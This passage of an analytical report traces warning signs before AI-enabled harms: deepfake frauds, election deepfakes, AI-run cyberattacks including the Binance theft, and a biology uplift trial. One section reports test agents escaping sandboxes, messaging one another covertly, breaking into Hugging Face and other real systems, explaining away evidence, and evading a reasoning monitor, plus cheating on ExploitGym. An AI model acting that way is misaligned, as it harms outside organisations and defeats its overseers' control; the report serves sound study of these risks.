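The use of AI is much better established in the fraud on Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, with an invitation to a video conference about confidential transactions. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Police told reporters that everyone else on the call was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

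*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, states that police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from clips they found online. Early reports had given the impression of a live meeting with several convincing impostors. The fraudsters played the video, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text message, so the employee never had a conversation with the fake officer. Any unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording.

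In May of that year, fraudsters used the same method on a trading company's employee, who sent nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting of almost 30 minutes. In Italy, fraudsters cloned the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and persuaded a businessman to send nearly €1 million abroad. Italian police announced in February 2025 that they had found and frozen the money, according to Reuters' *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice* (2025).

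A year later, thieves stole a far larger sum from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. The chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. Then someone who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm phoned to confirm it. Fideuram sent €95 million ($108 million) abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources for the claim that the voice was cloned, and the bank declined to comment. The sources said about €53 million had been recovered and about €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

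The threshold for harm at scale here is $100 million lost in a year to frauds that used a cloned voice or face. Losses in the Fideuram case alone exceeded that in February 2026, if the sources are right and the money later recovered counts as lost.

| Sign | Who could see it at the time | Lead time to first reported fraud, March 2019 | Lead time to Arup, January 2024 | Maximum lead time to harm at scale, February 2026 |
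|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, September 2016 | Public | 30 months | 7 years 4 months | 9 years 5 months |
| Lyrebird, April 2017 | Public | 23 months | 6 years 9 months | 8 years 10 months |
| Energy company fraud, March 2019 | Company, then insurer | – | 4 years 10 months | 6 years 11 months |
| News of that fraud, August 2019 | Public | – | 4 years 5 months | 6 years 6 months |
| News of the Arup fraud, February 2024 | Public | – | – | 24 months |
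| News of the Crosetto fraud, February 2025 | Public | – | – | 12 months |

The news in August 2019 was the first actionable warning. It described the impersonated boss, the foreign supplier and the one-hour deadline, and any finance department could then have required staff to call back before making an unusual payment. There is no record of how long companies take to introduce such a rule, so usable lead time is left blank, but few companies could need as long as 4 years 5 months.

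Calling back to verify a request only works if staff use a number they already have. At Fideuram the fraudsters supplied their own confirmation, which may have made the request more convincing than the message alone would have been.

### What the loss figures count

Harm at scale may have come well before February 2026. Hong Kong police handled three deepfake frauds in 2024. Besides the Arup and trading company cases, they included an online dating scheme involving more than HK$360 million, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*. The three cases totaled about HK$564 million, or roughly $72 million. Some of the money in the dating scheme may have been taken before 2024, and fake faces were only one part of that deception. Even so, similar frauds elsewhere could easily have taken the world total past $100 million that year.

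The best-known official figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's internet crime centre received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. If cloned voices or faces played a part in an eighth of the AI-related losses, losses in the United States alone passed the threshold that year.

That fraction is unknown because the FBI counts any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence as AI-related. The total therefore includes scams in which chatbots write messages to victims as well as those that use cloned voices, and by this definition it would also include a fake investment in an AI company. Investment scams account for $632 million of the total. Business email compromise, the FBI's term for frauds more like those on Arup and the energy company, accounts for only $30 million, from 135 complaints.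 Arup alone lost nearly that much. Victims of "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative in trouble, reported losing just over $5 million.

The count also misses victims who never realised that AI was involved. The FBI infers that there are many of them, because losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, but many of those scams may not have used AI. Still, a victim completely fooled by a cloned voice has no reason to mention AI, so the most successful frauds are the most likely to go uncounted.

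There is also no earlier figure to compare with the one for 2025. The report's three-year tables for victims aged 60 and over mark AI-related complaints as not captured in 2023 and 2024. Losses could have passed the threshold in any of several years without appearing in the statistics. A higher figure for 2026 might partly reflect more people mentioning AI in their complaints.

Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023, but a few large cases dominate them. Online fraud losses in the city rose by 37 per cent in the first five months of 2024, to HK$2.2 billion, although the number of reports rose by less than 1 per cent. A police insider told Lo (2024) that two deepfake cases explained part of the increase in losses. If those were the Arup and trading company cases, they account for about a third of the increase, and nearly all of that third comes from Arup.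 The city's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025 again involved a deepfake. The fraudsters impersonated an acquaintance of the victim and diverted HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025).

The legislator who questioned the Hong Kong government in June 2024 cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter, but police had received only three cases since the start of 2023. A company's count of the attempts it detects can be accurate and still differ from the number of crimes victims report, which is the only one of the two that shows harm.

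### Election warnings since 2018

In 2018 two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, warned in *Deep Fakes* that someone could release a forgery just before a vote, too late for anyone to refute it. They also predicted a "liar's dividend", meaning that politicians would find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Much of the public worry that followed was about the 2020 American presidential election. No deepfake is known to have noticeably affected that election, so warnings that named it were false alarms.

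Experiments from that period suggest one reason was that political liars in 2020 had little to gain from the extra work of making a deepfake. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of BuzzFeed's fake Obama video, which left more of them uncertain than deceived. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger invented political scandals and presented them to Americans as fake video, fake audio or text. The videos convinced more than two in five viewers, but were no more convincing than the same story in audio or text.

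About five years after Chesney and Citron warned of forgeries released just before a vote, one appeared in Slovakia as an audio recording. It spread two days before the election of 30 September 2023, and in it the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both denied it, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. A legal ban on campaigning just before the vote made it harder to respond. Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points.

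Some commentators called this the first election decided by a deepfake. To change which party came first, the recording needed to move about 2.5 per cent of all voters directly from his party to the winner, or keep twice as many of his supporters at home. That would be a large effect for one recording in two days, but not an impossible one. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that the claim ignored other causes, including widespread distrust of institutions and pro-Russian messages from Slovak politicians. Nobody measured voters' intentions just before and after they heard the recording, so its effect cannot now be established.

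On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Biden won easily. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of such calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, ruled 18 days after the calls that an existing law on automated calls covered AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

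Researchers expected worse from the rest of 2024, when dozens of countries voted. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes worldwide and judged that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones could have been replaced cheaply without AI. These studies cannot rule out small effects or fakes that circulated in private messages, but they are good evidence that election deepfakes were not as widespread as predicted.

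Forgers were still targeting elections in October 2025, when a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election days before the vote. She won by a wide margin. The Hong Kong government said it planned a rapid response team to refute false information around the city's elections that year.

The prediction that a deepfake will swing an election has no deadline, so it cannot be proved wrong. It may also be impossible to confirm, because voters decide for many reasons and cast their ballots in secret. The liar's dividend is easier to test. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could win back some support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal but not when they had seen it on video,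 nearly the reverse of what the warnings about deepfakes implied.

A fake voice is easier to use for fraud than for politics. A fraudster has to fool only one person for an hour and can ask that person to keep quiet, whereas someone who forges a political speech has to persuade many people in public while opponents and journalists look for mistakes.

### What banks, telephone companies and police knew first

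| Fraud | First to know | Public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy company | Company, then insurer, from March 2019 | 30 August 2019 | About 5 months |
| Arup | Police, 29 January 2024 | By 5 February 2024; Arup named on 17 May | At most 7 days; 109 days for the name |
| Fideuram | Bank, then several countries' authorities, from February 2026 | 25 September 2026 | About 7 months |

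Hong Kong's lenders also had an early sign. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a gang used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. Police discovered the scheme through their own intelligence work and arrested nine people in August 2023. The first applications came 16 months before the Arup fraud. They showed that criminals were already using fake faces to get money, but nothing in them pointed to a staged meeting with a chief financial officer.

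A bank can see an unusual series of payments, but not the call that led to them. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, which helped recover more than half of the money. Such payment records are useful for stopping fraud whether or not AI is involved, but they do little to date the first use of AI because they do not show whether a caller used it.

Telephone companies usually see numbers and call volumes but do not listen to calls. That information should have been enough to flag the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, which displayed the number of a former state party official. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, gave them the highest rating for a caller's right to use a number. It could have checked the customer's right to the number without analysing the voice. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC. No telephone company had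 a similar opportunity in the Arup fraud, because the fraudsters used email, video and text messages.

Victims have good reasons to keep a fraud quiet, including embarrassment and the police investigation, but Euler Hermes described the 2019 fraud without identifying its client. A similar anonymous account from Fideuram in the spring of 2026 could have warned other private banks about the fake lawyer's call months before the newspapers did.

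## AI misuse in cyberattacks and biology

Fraudsters who cloned voices and faces still planned and ran the frauds themselves, but by 2025 criminals were using AI agents to do much of the work of breaking into computers. An agent is a program that lets a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, use tools such as a web browser and carry out a long task step by step. AI might also help people make biological weapons, but nobody has documented a biological attack that AI made possible.

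### The 2018 forecasts

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered AI that existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecasts run to February 2023. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. The public examples were experiments by researchers trying to improve security. In one, a system wrote personalised tweets to get people to click on a link.

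The scenarios were meant as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, so the table is only a rough test. It covers the computer security scenarios and one cited survey. "Late" means after February 2023.

| Forecast | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals imitate voices with synthetic speech | Borne out, if the voice was synthetic | British energy company fraud, March 2019 |
| Criminals automate personalised deception, eventually including video | Borne out late | Arup fraud, January 2024 |
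| AI speeds up the discovery of new flaws | Borne out late as a capability | OpenAI's agents found new flaws during tests, July 2026 |
| AI hacking tools respond to what they find | Borne out late | Extortion and espionage, 2025 |
| AI handles criminals' routine work, such as messages to ransomware victims | Borne out late | AI-written ransom demands, 2025 |
| Attackers exploit the AI that their victims use | Borne out late | Binance theft, October 2026 |
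| AI picks victims by wealth and willingness to pay | Untestable | Criminals rarely reveal how they chose a victim |
| Crowds of agents imitate human visitors and overwhelm a website | Untestable | Simple scripts can look the same |
| Attackers work out the parameters of a remote AI system by questioning it | Not borne out | Researchers recovered part of some commercial models in 2024, but no known attack has recovered a whole one |
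| Attackers use AI within 12 months, according to 62 per cent of those surveyed at a security conference | Not borne out on the public record | First reported case in March 2019, after the deadline |

The forecasts were right about the direction, partly because they were loosely worded, but mostly too early. For example, Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to corrupt the data an AI system learns from, but the Binance thieves are not known to have used the company's tool that way. The survey result is also less clear than it looks, because attackers could have used AI in 2018 without anybody noticing.

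The most dramatic scenario has not come true. In it, ransomware called "WannaLaugh" used dozens of newly discovered flaws to infect hundreds of millions of devices and forced tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. The scenario was evidently inspired by WannaCry, which had struck nine months earlier.

The forecasts were a weak signal for a company's security staff in 2018. They described kinds of attack in general terms, and the usual advice to install patches and limit access would have been the same without them.

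### From demonstrations to attacks

Automated systems could attack software without human help before language models could. In 2016 the US military's research agency held a contest in which automated systems attacked one another's software while defending their own. The winner then did badly against human experts, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois gave the first demonstrations of cyberattacks by language-model agents in early 2024. In February the group reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 could break into test websites. In April it tested an agent on 15 real flaws that were already public. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when given the public description of the flaw, but only 7 per cent without it. The experiment showed that AI could quickly turn a published warning into an attack, but it was much weaker evidence that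 AI could find flaws nobody knew about.

Developers were also running their own tests. Anthropic began in February 2025 with 40 exercises in which a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. By 2026 developers had moved on to testing whether models could find and exploit flaws in real software. According to figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before July 2026 the company's models had together produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 tasks (78 per cent) in one such test, ExploitGym. Some of those answers may have come from cheating, which the company found to be common.

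Hackers began using language models before the demonstrations. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using them for research, translation and help with code, which saved the groups a little effort. On 27 August 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The agent also analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand.

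On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that there is growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, but that evidence comes largely from AI companies. A company can see what people do with its own models, but not what a criminal does with a downloaded model on a private computer. AI may therefore have been used in attacks well before the first reported case.

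### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) sets out the company's account of the preparations:

- In June an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
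- In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after an interview with a company that did not exist.
- On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers.
- Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

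AI was therefore one step among several, and the thieves used an AI tool that the victim had installed. Security experts had warned about fake job interviews for years. The published account does not show whether the thieves could have reached the developers' computers without the AI tool. They already controlled a computer inside the company, so they might well have found another way.

The threshold for harm at scale here is $1 billion lost in a year to intrusions in which AI carried out an essential step. The Binance theft passed that threshold only if the AI tool was essential to it, and the last column below depends on the assumption that it was.

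| Sign | Who could see it at the time | Lead time to AI-run extortion, August 2025 | Lead time to harm at scale, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hacking contest, August 2016 | Public | 9 years | 10 years 2 months |
| Brundage and colleagues' forecasts, February 2018 | Public | 7 years 6 months | 8 years 8 months |
| Agent exploits known flaws, April 2024 | Public | 16 months | 30 months |
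| Report of AI-run extortion, August 2025 | Anthropic, then public | – | 14 months |
| Report of AI-run espionage, November 2025 | Anthropic, then public | – | 11 months |

The figures in the third column are maximums, because the extortion began before Anthropic reported it. Usable lead time is blank for both columns. The April 2024 experiment was a good reason to install patches faster, but nobody has shown that faster patching would have protected the 17 organisations, and the thieves at Binance got in by deceiving employees.

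Binance itself had more specific warning. The June incident, four to five months before the theft, showed that somebody was trying to get at the wallet team. Yet the company lacked a quick way to cancel the permissions that the thieves had given themselves. It had to devise one during the attack, while the thieves went on moving money for nearly four hours. They had taken the first 233 million units of one currency in four minutes, so an alarm that sounded when the transfers began was bound to come too late to save those. Binance devised the procedure in hours under pressure, so it could have done so in the months after June.

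### Whether the intervals are shrinking

The lead times in the first column fall from nine years after the 2016 contest to 16 months after the 2024 experiment, but the two demonstrations are hardly comparable. The contest used specialised systems that few people could have built or run. The experiment used GPT-4, which anybody could pay to use, and a demonstration with a product already on sale is naturally closer to misuse.

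The result also depends on what counts as use. If help with translation and code counts, hackers were already using language models when the first agent demonstration appeared, so the interval is zero. Synthetic media show no steady trend either, since misuse followed the Obama video much sooner than it followed Lyrebird's voice demonstration.

The 14 months from the first AI-run extortion to the Binance theft measure a different stage, so they cannot settle the question. A fair test would compare the same stage for successive abilities. For example, it could compare the time from the first agent that exploits a known flaw to the first criminal use of such an agent with the same interval for agents that discover new flaws. The second interval has hardly begun. OpenAI's agents found and combined several new flaws in July 2026, and the company expects many other models, including ones anyone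 can download, to reach similar ability soon.

The evidence suggests that defenders should expect criminals to adopt a capable AI product within about a year and a half of it going on sale, and perhaps immediately. It does not show that this interval is getting shorter.

### Agents that acted on outside systems during tests

In July 2026, during security tests, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this without being told to, while trying to find the answers to their test questions. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

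OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed that agents meant to work separately were leaving messages for one another and that some were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same activity, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation and repaired the affected system. But the people in charge did not know about the messages or did not realise what they meant. Ansoff's filters describe this quite well, since the information was inside the company but did not affect the decision.

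The agents first broke into an outside customer's application on 9 July and into Hugging Face on 11 July. The late May observation came about six weeks earlier but was a weak signal. Anyone able to stop the test could have acted on the 27 June alert, because it identified the agents and how they were communicating. Stopping a test takes a day at most, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, the same day that a later alert made the problem clear. The 27 June alert therefore gave at least 11 days of usable lead time before the first outside intrusion and 13 days before the one at Hugging Face.

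Those figures apply only to stopping the tests without restarting them. Repairing the system and continuing the tests did not work. The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the repair as complete.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face therefore noticed the harm first, although OpenAI had been the first to see the early signs.

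OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

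The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, among 141,006 test runs. Like the Stuxnet file on the public malware scanner, it had gone unnoticed, but Anthropic could have searched its own records at any time. In August, while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found runs that its first search had left out, and they contained a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

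In another incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was supposed to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| Event | Date | Developer found it | Public disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
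|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19 to 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | August | After 31 August | At least 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | 9 October | 83 days |

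For the first three of Anthropic's cases, nearly all the delay came before the company looked. It began notifying the organisations three days after finding the cases, and told the public after six. Because it moved so quickly, it published a judgement in July that it later withdrew. It had described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, mainly because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless. Its tests before release had not shown that the problem was this serious.

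Monitoring should shorten the delays, though perhaps not in every case. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old records, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried the company most, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

None of these events was a criminal attack, so the dates of misuse above do not include them. But they show that the ability exists, and the developers knew this weeks or months before outsiders could have.

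### Biology

For biology, the first harm would be the first injury from a biological agent that someone made or obtained with substantial help from AI. No such case is known, so the lead time cannot yet be measured.

The best-known early sign concerned chemical weapons. In March 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had set software for designing medicines to look for poisonous molecules, which it normally avoids. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. To turn such a list into a weapon, somebody would still have to get the ingredients and produce the substance without being caught or killed. The paper was a weak signal for biology, showing that software built for medicine could easily serve the opposite purpose. No harm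 has followed in the 4 years 9 months since, so the lead time is at least that long.

AI developers created a different sort of sign by deciding in advance which abilities would require stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests run on Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold, but as a precaution it added safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers made similar decisions that year because their tests could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

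"Could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "found", so these decisions are not evidence that the models were dangerous. Unlike most responses in the earlier cases, the safeguards came before any known harm, but each developer's safeguards cover only its own models.

The best direct evidence about novices comes from the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Each person worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that represented steps in building a virus from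 its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so, or 5.2 per cent, against five of the 76 without it, or 6.6 per cent:

Risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few successes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

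Other results suggested a small benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

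The trial is useful evidence against the idea that a chatbot in mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist over a summer. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them. The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder.

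The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. It produced far fewer successes than the researchers had planned for, and they calculate that, at the actual success rate, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result also does not carry over to later models. The newest models in the trial were six months old when the paper appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations. Better models could correct some of the failures. In one task, for example, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell. Other limits, such as the need for steady hands and a practised eye, may change more slowly. Users may also get better at asking for help, as two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The trial did not test people with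 some training, who would be better at spotting a wrong answer.

Repeating the trial with current models would help, but it would have to be larger. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6 per cent (p₁) to about 12.3 per cent (p₂). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that with the usual one-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 315

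That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had in their trial, which took eight weeks of laboratory time and another six months to publish.

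## Which sources gave the most warning

AI misuse in biology is the last hazard on the list, and the table below compares them all. The kind of source is in brackets after each sign. A question mark after a date means that it is disputed or depends on an assumption, and "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Hazard | Earliest sign | Actionable warning | First harm | Harm at scale | Usable lead time |
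|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced pathogens | Mousepox result, January 2001 (publication) | None | Open | Open | – |
| Stuxnet | Hidden traces only, from November 2005 (archives) | None | June 2009 to July 2010 | No threshold set | None |
| Ukrainian blackouts | Aurora test, March 2007 (demonstration) | None for the method used | December 2015 | December 2015 | None |
| Generators destroyed by the Aurora method | Motor test, 2006 (demonstration) | Advisory, June 2007 (demonstration) | Open | Open | – |
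| WannaCry | Shadow Brokers' listing, January 2017 (leak) | Patch, March 2017 (software maker) | May 2017 | May 2017 | +56 days if prepared, −28 days if not |
| Islamic State drones | Aum Shinrikyo's helicopters, 1993–94 (purchase) | Air base video, August 2014 (propaganda) | October 2016 | March–May 2017? | +20 months for no-fly zones; −6 to −4 months for military defences |
| Drones against Saudi oil | Wreckage, September 2016 (small incident) | Pumping-station attack, May 2019 (small incident) | May 2019 | September 2019 | −6 days, give or take 30 |
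| Iranian drones in Ukraine | UN description of the type, January 2020 (experts) | US announcement, July 2022 (intelligence) | By September 2022 | By mid-2025 | −65 days before first use |
| Synthetic sexual images | GAN paper, June 2014 (publication) | Cole's article, December 2017 (small incident) | November 2017 | By January 2026 | −58 days for Reddit's ban; +6 years 2 months for a US law |
| Fraud with cloned voices and faces | WaveNet, September 2016 (publication) | News of the energy company fraud, August 2019 (small incident) | March 2019? | By February 2026? | Unknown |
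| A deepfake that decides an election | Law professors' warning, 2018 (experts) | None | Open | Open | – |
| Break-ins run by AI | Hacking contest, August 2016 (demonstration) | First break-in at Binance, June 2026 (small incident) | By August 2025 | October 2026? | About 4 months, for Binance only |
| OpenAI's agents at large | Staff observation, late May 2026 (monitoring) | Alert, 27 June 2026 (monitoring) | 9 July 2026 | None | +11 days |
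| Biological attack with AI's help | Toxic molecules paper, March 2022 (publication) | None | Open | Open | – |

Nine of the 14 hazards had an actionable warning. Four of these warnings came from small incidents, and all four came at the same time as the first harm or after it, so they could help only later victims. The other five came from a government test, a software patch, an armed group's own video, an intelligence announcement and a monitoring alert.

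General warnings from experts rarely contained enough detail to act on. One exception was Anderljung and Hazell's 2023 warning about image generators, but the abuse had already begun by then.

### Comparing the kinds of source

The next table measures lead time to the first harm and leaves out open cases, except in the last column.

| Kind of source | Lead time to first harm | What it revealed | Who could see it | False alarms |
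|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications and demonstrations | 4 months to 9 years | A method | Usually the public | Unknown; no known misuse of the five pathogen results |
| Expert warnings | 2 months to 14 years | A type of attack, occasionally a supplier or target | Usually the public | Seven of eight testable forecasts from 2018 missed their deadline |
| Purchases | 14 months to 23 years | Goods and a delivery address, rarely the purpose | Sellers and payment companies, later police | Unknown |
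| Failed or small incidents | 10 months to 14 years | A method, often an actor and a type of target | Victims, soldiers or police | Unknown |
| Leaks | 4 weeks to 4 months | The exact tool, once published | The public | Unknown |
| Technical archives and monitoring | 12 days to 6 weeks; 19 to 32 months for the unread Stuxnet file | Exact details, for someone able to decipher them | Mostly the owner of the records | Unknown |
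| Hobbyist communities | None | A method and its victims | Members | Unknown |

The last column is mostly empty because nobody records the odd purchases and strange forum posts that led to nothing. The best count is from VulnCheck, which found that 14 of every 1,000 published software flaws were exploited. If publishing a flaw counts as a warning of attack, well over 95 per cent of these warnings are false alarms, even allowing for attacks that nobody noticed.

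The figure for expert forecasts is also easy to misread, because five of the seven forecasts that missed their deadline came true later. Someone who began preparing for AI hacking tools in 2018 was early, which is a much smaller mistake than preparing for something that never happens.

The ranges overlap too much to rank the sources by lead time alone. The 23-year lead time for purchases comes from a Japanese cult that had no connection with the Islamic State. If only the Islamic State's own suppliers count, purchases gave 14 to 24 months of warning. The longest lead time for small incidents comes from the model aeroplanes that Colombian troops found in a guerrilla camp in 2002, which had just as little bearing on Iraq.

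### Does each kind of sign come in turn?

The dates suggest that papers and expert warnings come first, then purchases, then small incidents, but the cases support this sequence only loosely. The Islamic State's drones are the only completed case with all three kinds of sign, and in that case Aum Shinrikyo's purchase came before every expert warning. The sequence fits better from 2002 onwards, with testimony to the US Senate, then the IBACS orders, then a reported failed attack. In Saudi Arabia the order was reversed, as soldiers picked up a crashed drone in 2016 and experts wrote about it afterwards.

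Papers also come first partly because of how people write histories. Almost any technology descends from some published idea, and a historian can usually find an earlier one. Counting from the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, synthetic sexual images had a lead time of more than three years, but the first face-swapping software did not need that method. Purchases are harder to find, because most become public only if a prosecutor uses them in court.

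It is more certain that early signs from papers and experts did not show who would attack, where or when. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes the same trade-off between early and specific warning in military intelligence. Strategic warning concerns an enemy's general preparations for war, operational warning its military movements, and tactical warning the last steps before an attack. American and British intelligence warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months ahead. The danger became clearer as troops moved towards the border, and field hospitals appeared nearby on 19 February 2022, days before the invasion. France and Germany were still surprised, because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

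Small incidents come before large-scale harm partly by definition, since the first harm cannot come after harm becomes frequent. The time between them is what matters. It was four months for the attacks on Saudi oil, five to seven months for the Islamic State's drones and up to eight years for synthetic images. There was no interval for WannaCry or the Ukrainian blackouts. A worm copies itself, and a well-prepared team can make its first attack a large one, so neither has to start with small public incidents.

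People seem to believe incidents more readily than papers, as the 2014 pause in funding for pathogen research suggests. But believing a warning does not guarantee a good response. For example, WannaCry infected one English hospital trust seven months after other ransomware had struck it.

The best source of warning depends on the protection needed. Small incidents rank first for choosing a quick countermeasure, followed by leaks and monitoring alerts, which are just as precise but leave less time. For slow work such as passing a law or replacing hospital scanners, publications and expert warnings rank first, because the other sources usually arrive too late. Purchases rank below all of these. They might rank higher if one organisation could see many sellers' orders, but even the complete IBACS list pointed to the wrong kind of attack. Hobbyist forums rank last, though on thin evidence, because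 the record contains only one forum that mattered.

### Forecasts and scans checked afterwards

Checking every prediction on a list made in advance avoids the bias of studying only cases that ended in harm.

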